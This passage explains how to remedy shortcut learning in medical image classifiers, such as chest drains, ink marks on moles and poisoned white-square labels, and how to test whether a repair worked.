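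### Matching the remedy to the cause

Fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a natural shortcut. If a hospital fine-tunes its model on 1,000 new films with the same proportions as the original collection, 60 will show a collapsed lung with a drain and 9 will show a drain without a collapsed lung. The drain's likelihood ratio is still 60, so fine-tuning still rewards the model for using it. An attacker's white square does not appear in the new films, so fine-tuning on them no longer rewards the model's response to the square, but does not directly correct that response either.

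Rebalancing, by contrast, cannot correct false labels. In the pen-mark experiment, the malignant class contained 335 inked photographs, of which 294 showed benign moles. Adding 335 correctly labelled inked photographs to the benign class would stop ink from predicting the label. But the model would still train on 294 benign moles labelled as cancer, and because ink would no longer predict those labels, it might learn to associate features of the benign moles with cancer.

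Correcting the labels would fix this but create a different shortcut. The malignant class would have 41 inked photographs out of 3,056 (1.3%), and the benign class 294 out of 3,644 (8.1%). Ink would be six times as common in the benign class, and the model could learn to treat it as a sign that a mole is benign. The developers would have to correct the labels first and then balance the share of inked photographs between the classes.

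The table applies these remedies to four causes. It assumes that the fine-tuning data are accurate and come from the same hospital.

| Cause | Fine-tuning on clean data | Rebalancing | Correcting labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| White squares stamped on random images with false labels | May weaken the link | Breaks the link but keeps the false labels | Removes the link |
| Inked moles with false labels, by attack or accident | Helps if the new data include enough inked moles | Breaks the link but keeps the false labels | Removes the link but may leave the reverse one |
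| Drains that follow treatment | Keeps the link | Breaks the link | No effect |
| Insider who deleted the exceptions | At best restores the natural link | Impossible without new or recovered films | No effect |

The insider left no films showing both a drain and a healthy lung, so the hospital has none to repeat. It would have to recover the deleted films or collect others.

### When the pattern carries clinical information

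Removing a pattern can also remove useful information. Pacemakers are more common in patients with enlarged hearts, so a pacemaker is indirect evidence of an enlarged heart when the film is hard to read. A model that does not use this evidence may make more mistakes on such films. The same applies to metal implants in the bone X-rays labelled only normal or abnormal.

Ink is a harder case because it can reflect a dermatologist's suspicion. A model that uses ink may be more accurate, but partly because it repeats what the dermatologist already thought. This makes the model less useful as a second opinion, and the ink offers no help to a patient whose mole nobody has marked. Removing the dependence would be worthwhile even if measured accuracy fell.

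Developers could also keep such information out of the image model and enter it separately, such as in a note that the patient has a pacemaker. Doctors could then see how much it affected the result. Keeping the information out would be difficult with a drain that hides part of the lung, or with a patient's sex, which affects the anatomy throughout the film.

### Checking the repair

After any repair, developers should measure sensitivity and specificity separately on patients with and without the pattern, because a single score can hide the problem. In experiments by Won and colleagues, models that relied on the scanner's field strength reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same link between field strength and label, but did little better than guessing on unbiased images. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different patients and got much the same result.

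The rarest group often matters most, but its results are the least certain. If developers set aside a fifth of the 10,000 chest X-rays for testing, they would have only about 18 films with a drain and no collapsed lung. Even if the model raised no false alarms on these, its actual false positive rate for such films could be as high as 15% at the 95% confidence level. Developers would probably need to collect more of these films before relying on the repair.

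Images with and without the pattern may also differ in disease severity, so developers should add the pattern to some images and remove it from others, leaving everything else unchanged, then count how many diagnoses change. They also need control edits that don't alter the pattern.

It is important to test a retrained model both by removing the pattern from images and by adding it. The skin model that Nauta and colleagues retrained would have looked fully repaired if they had tested it only by removing charts.
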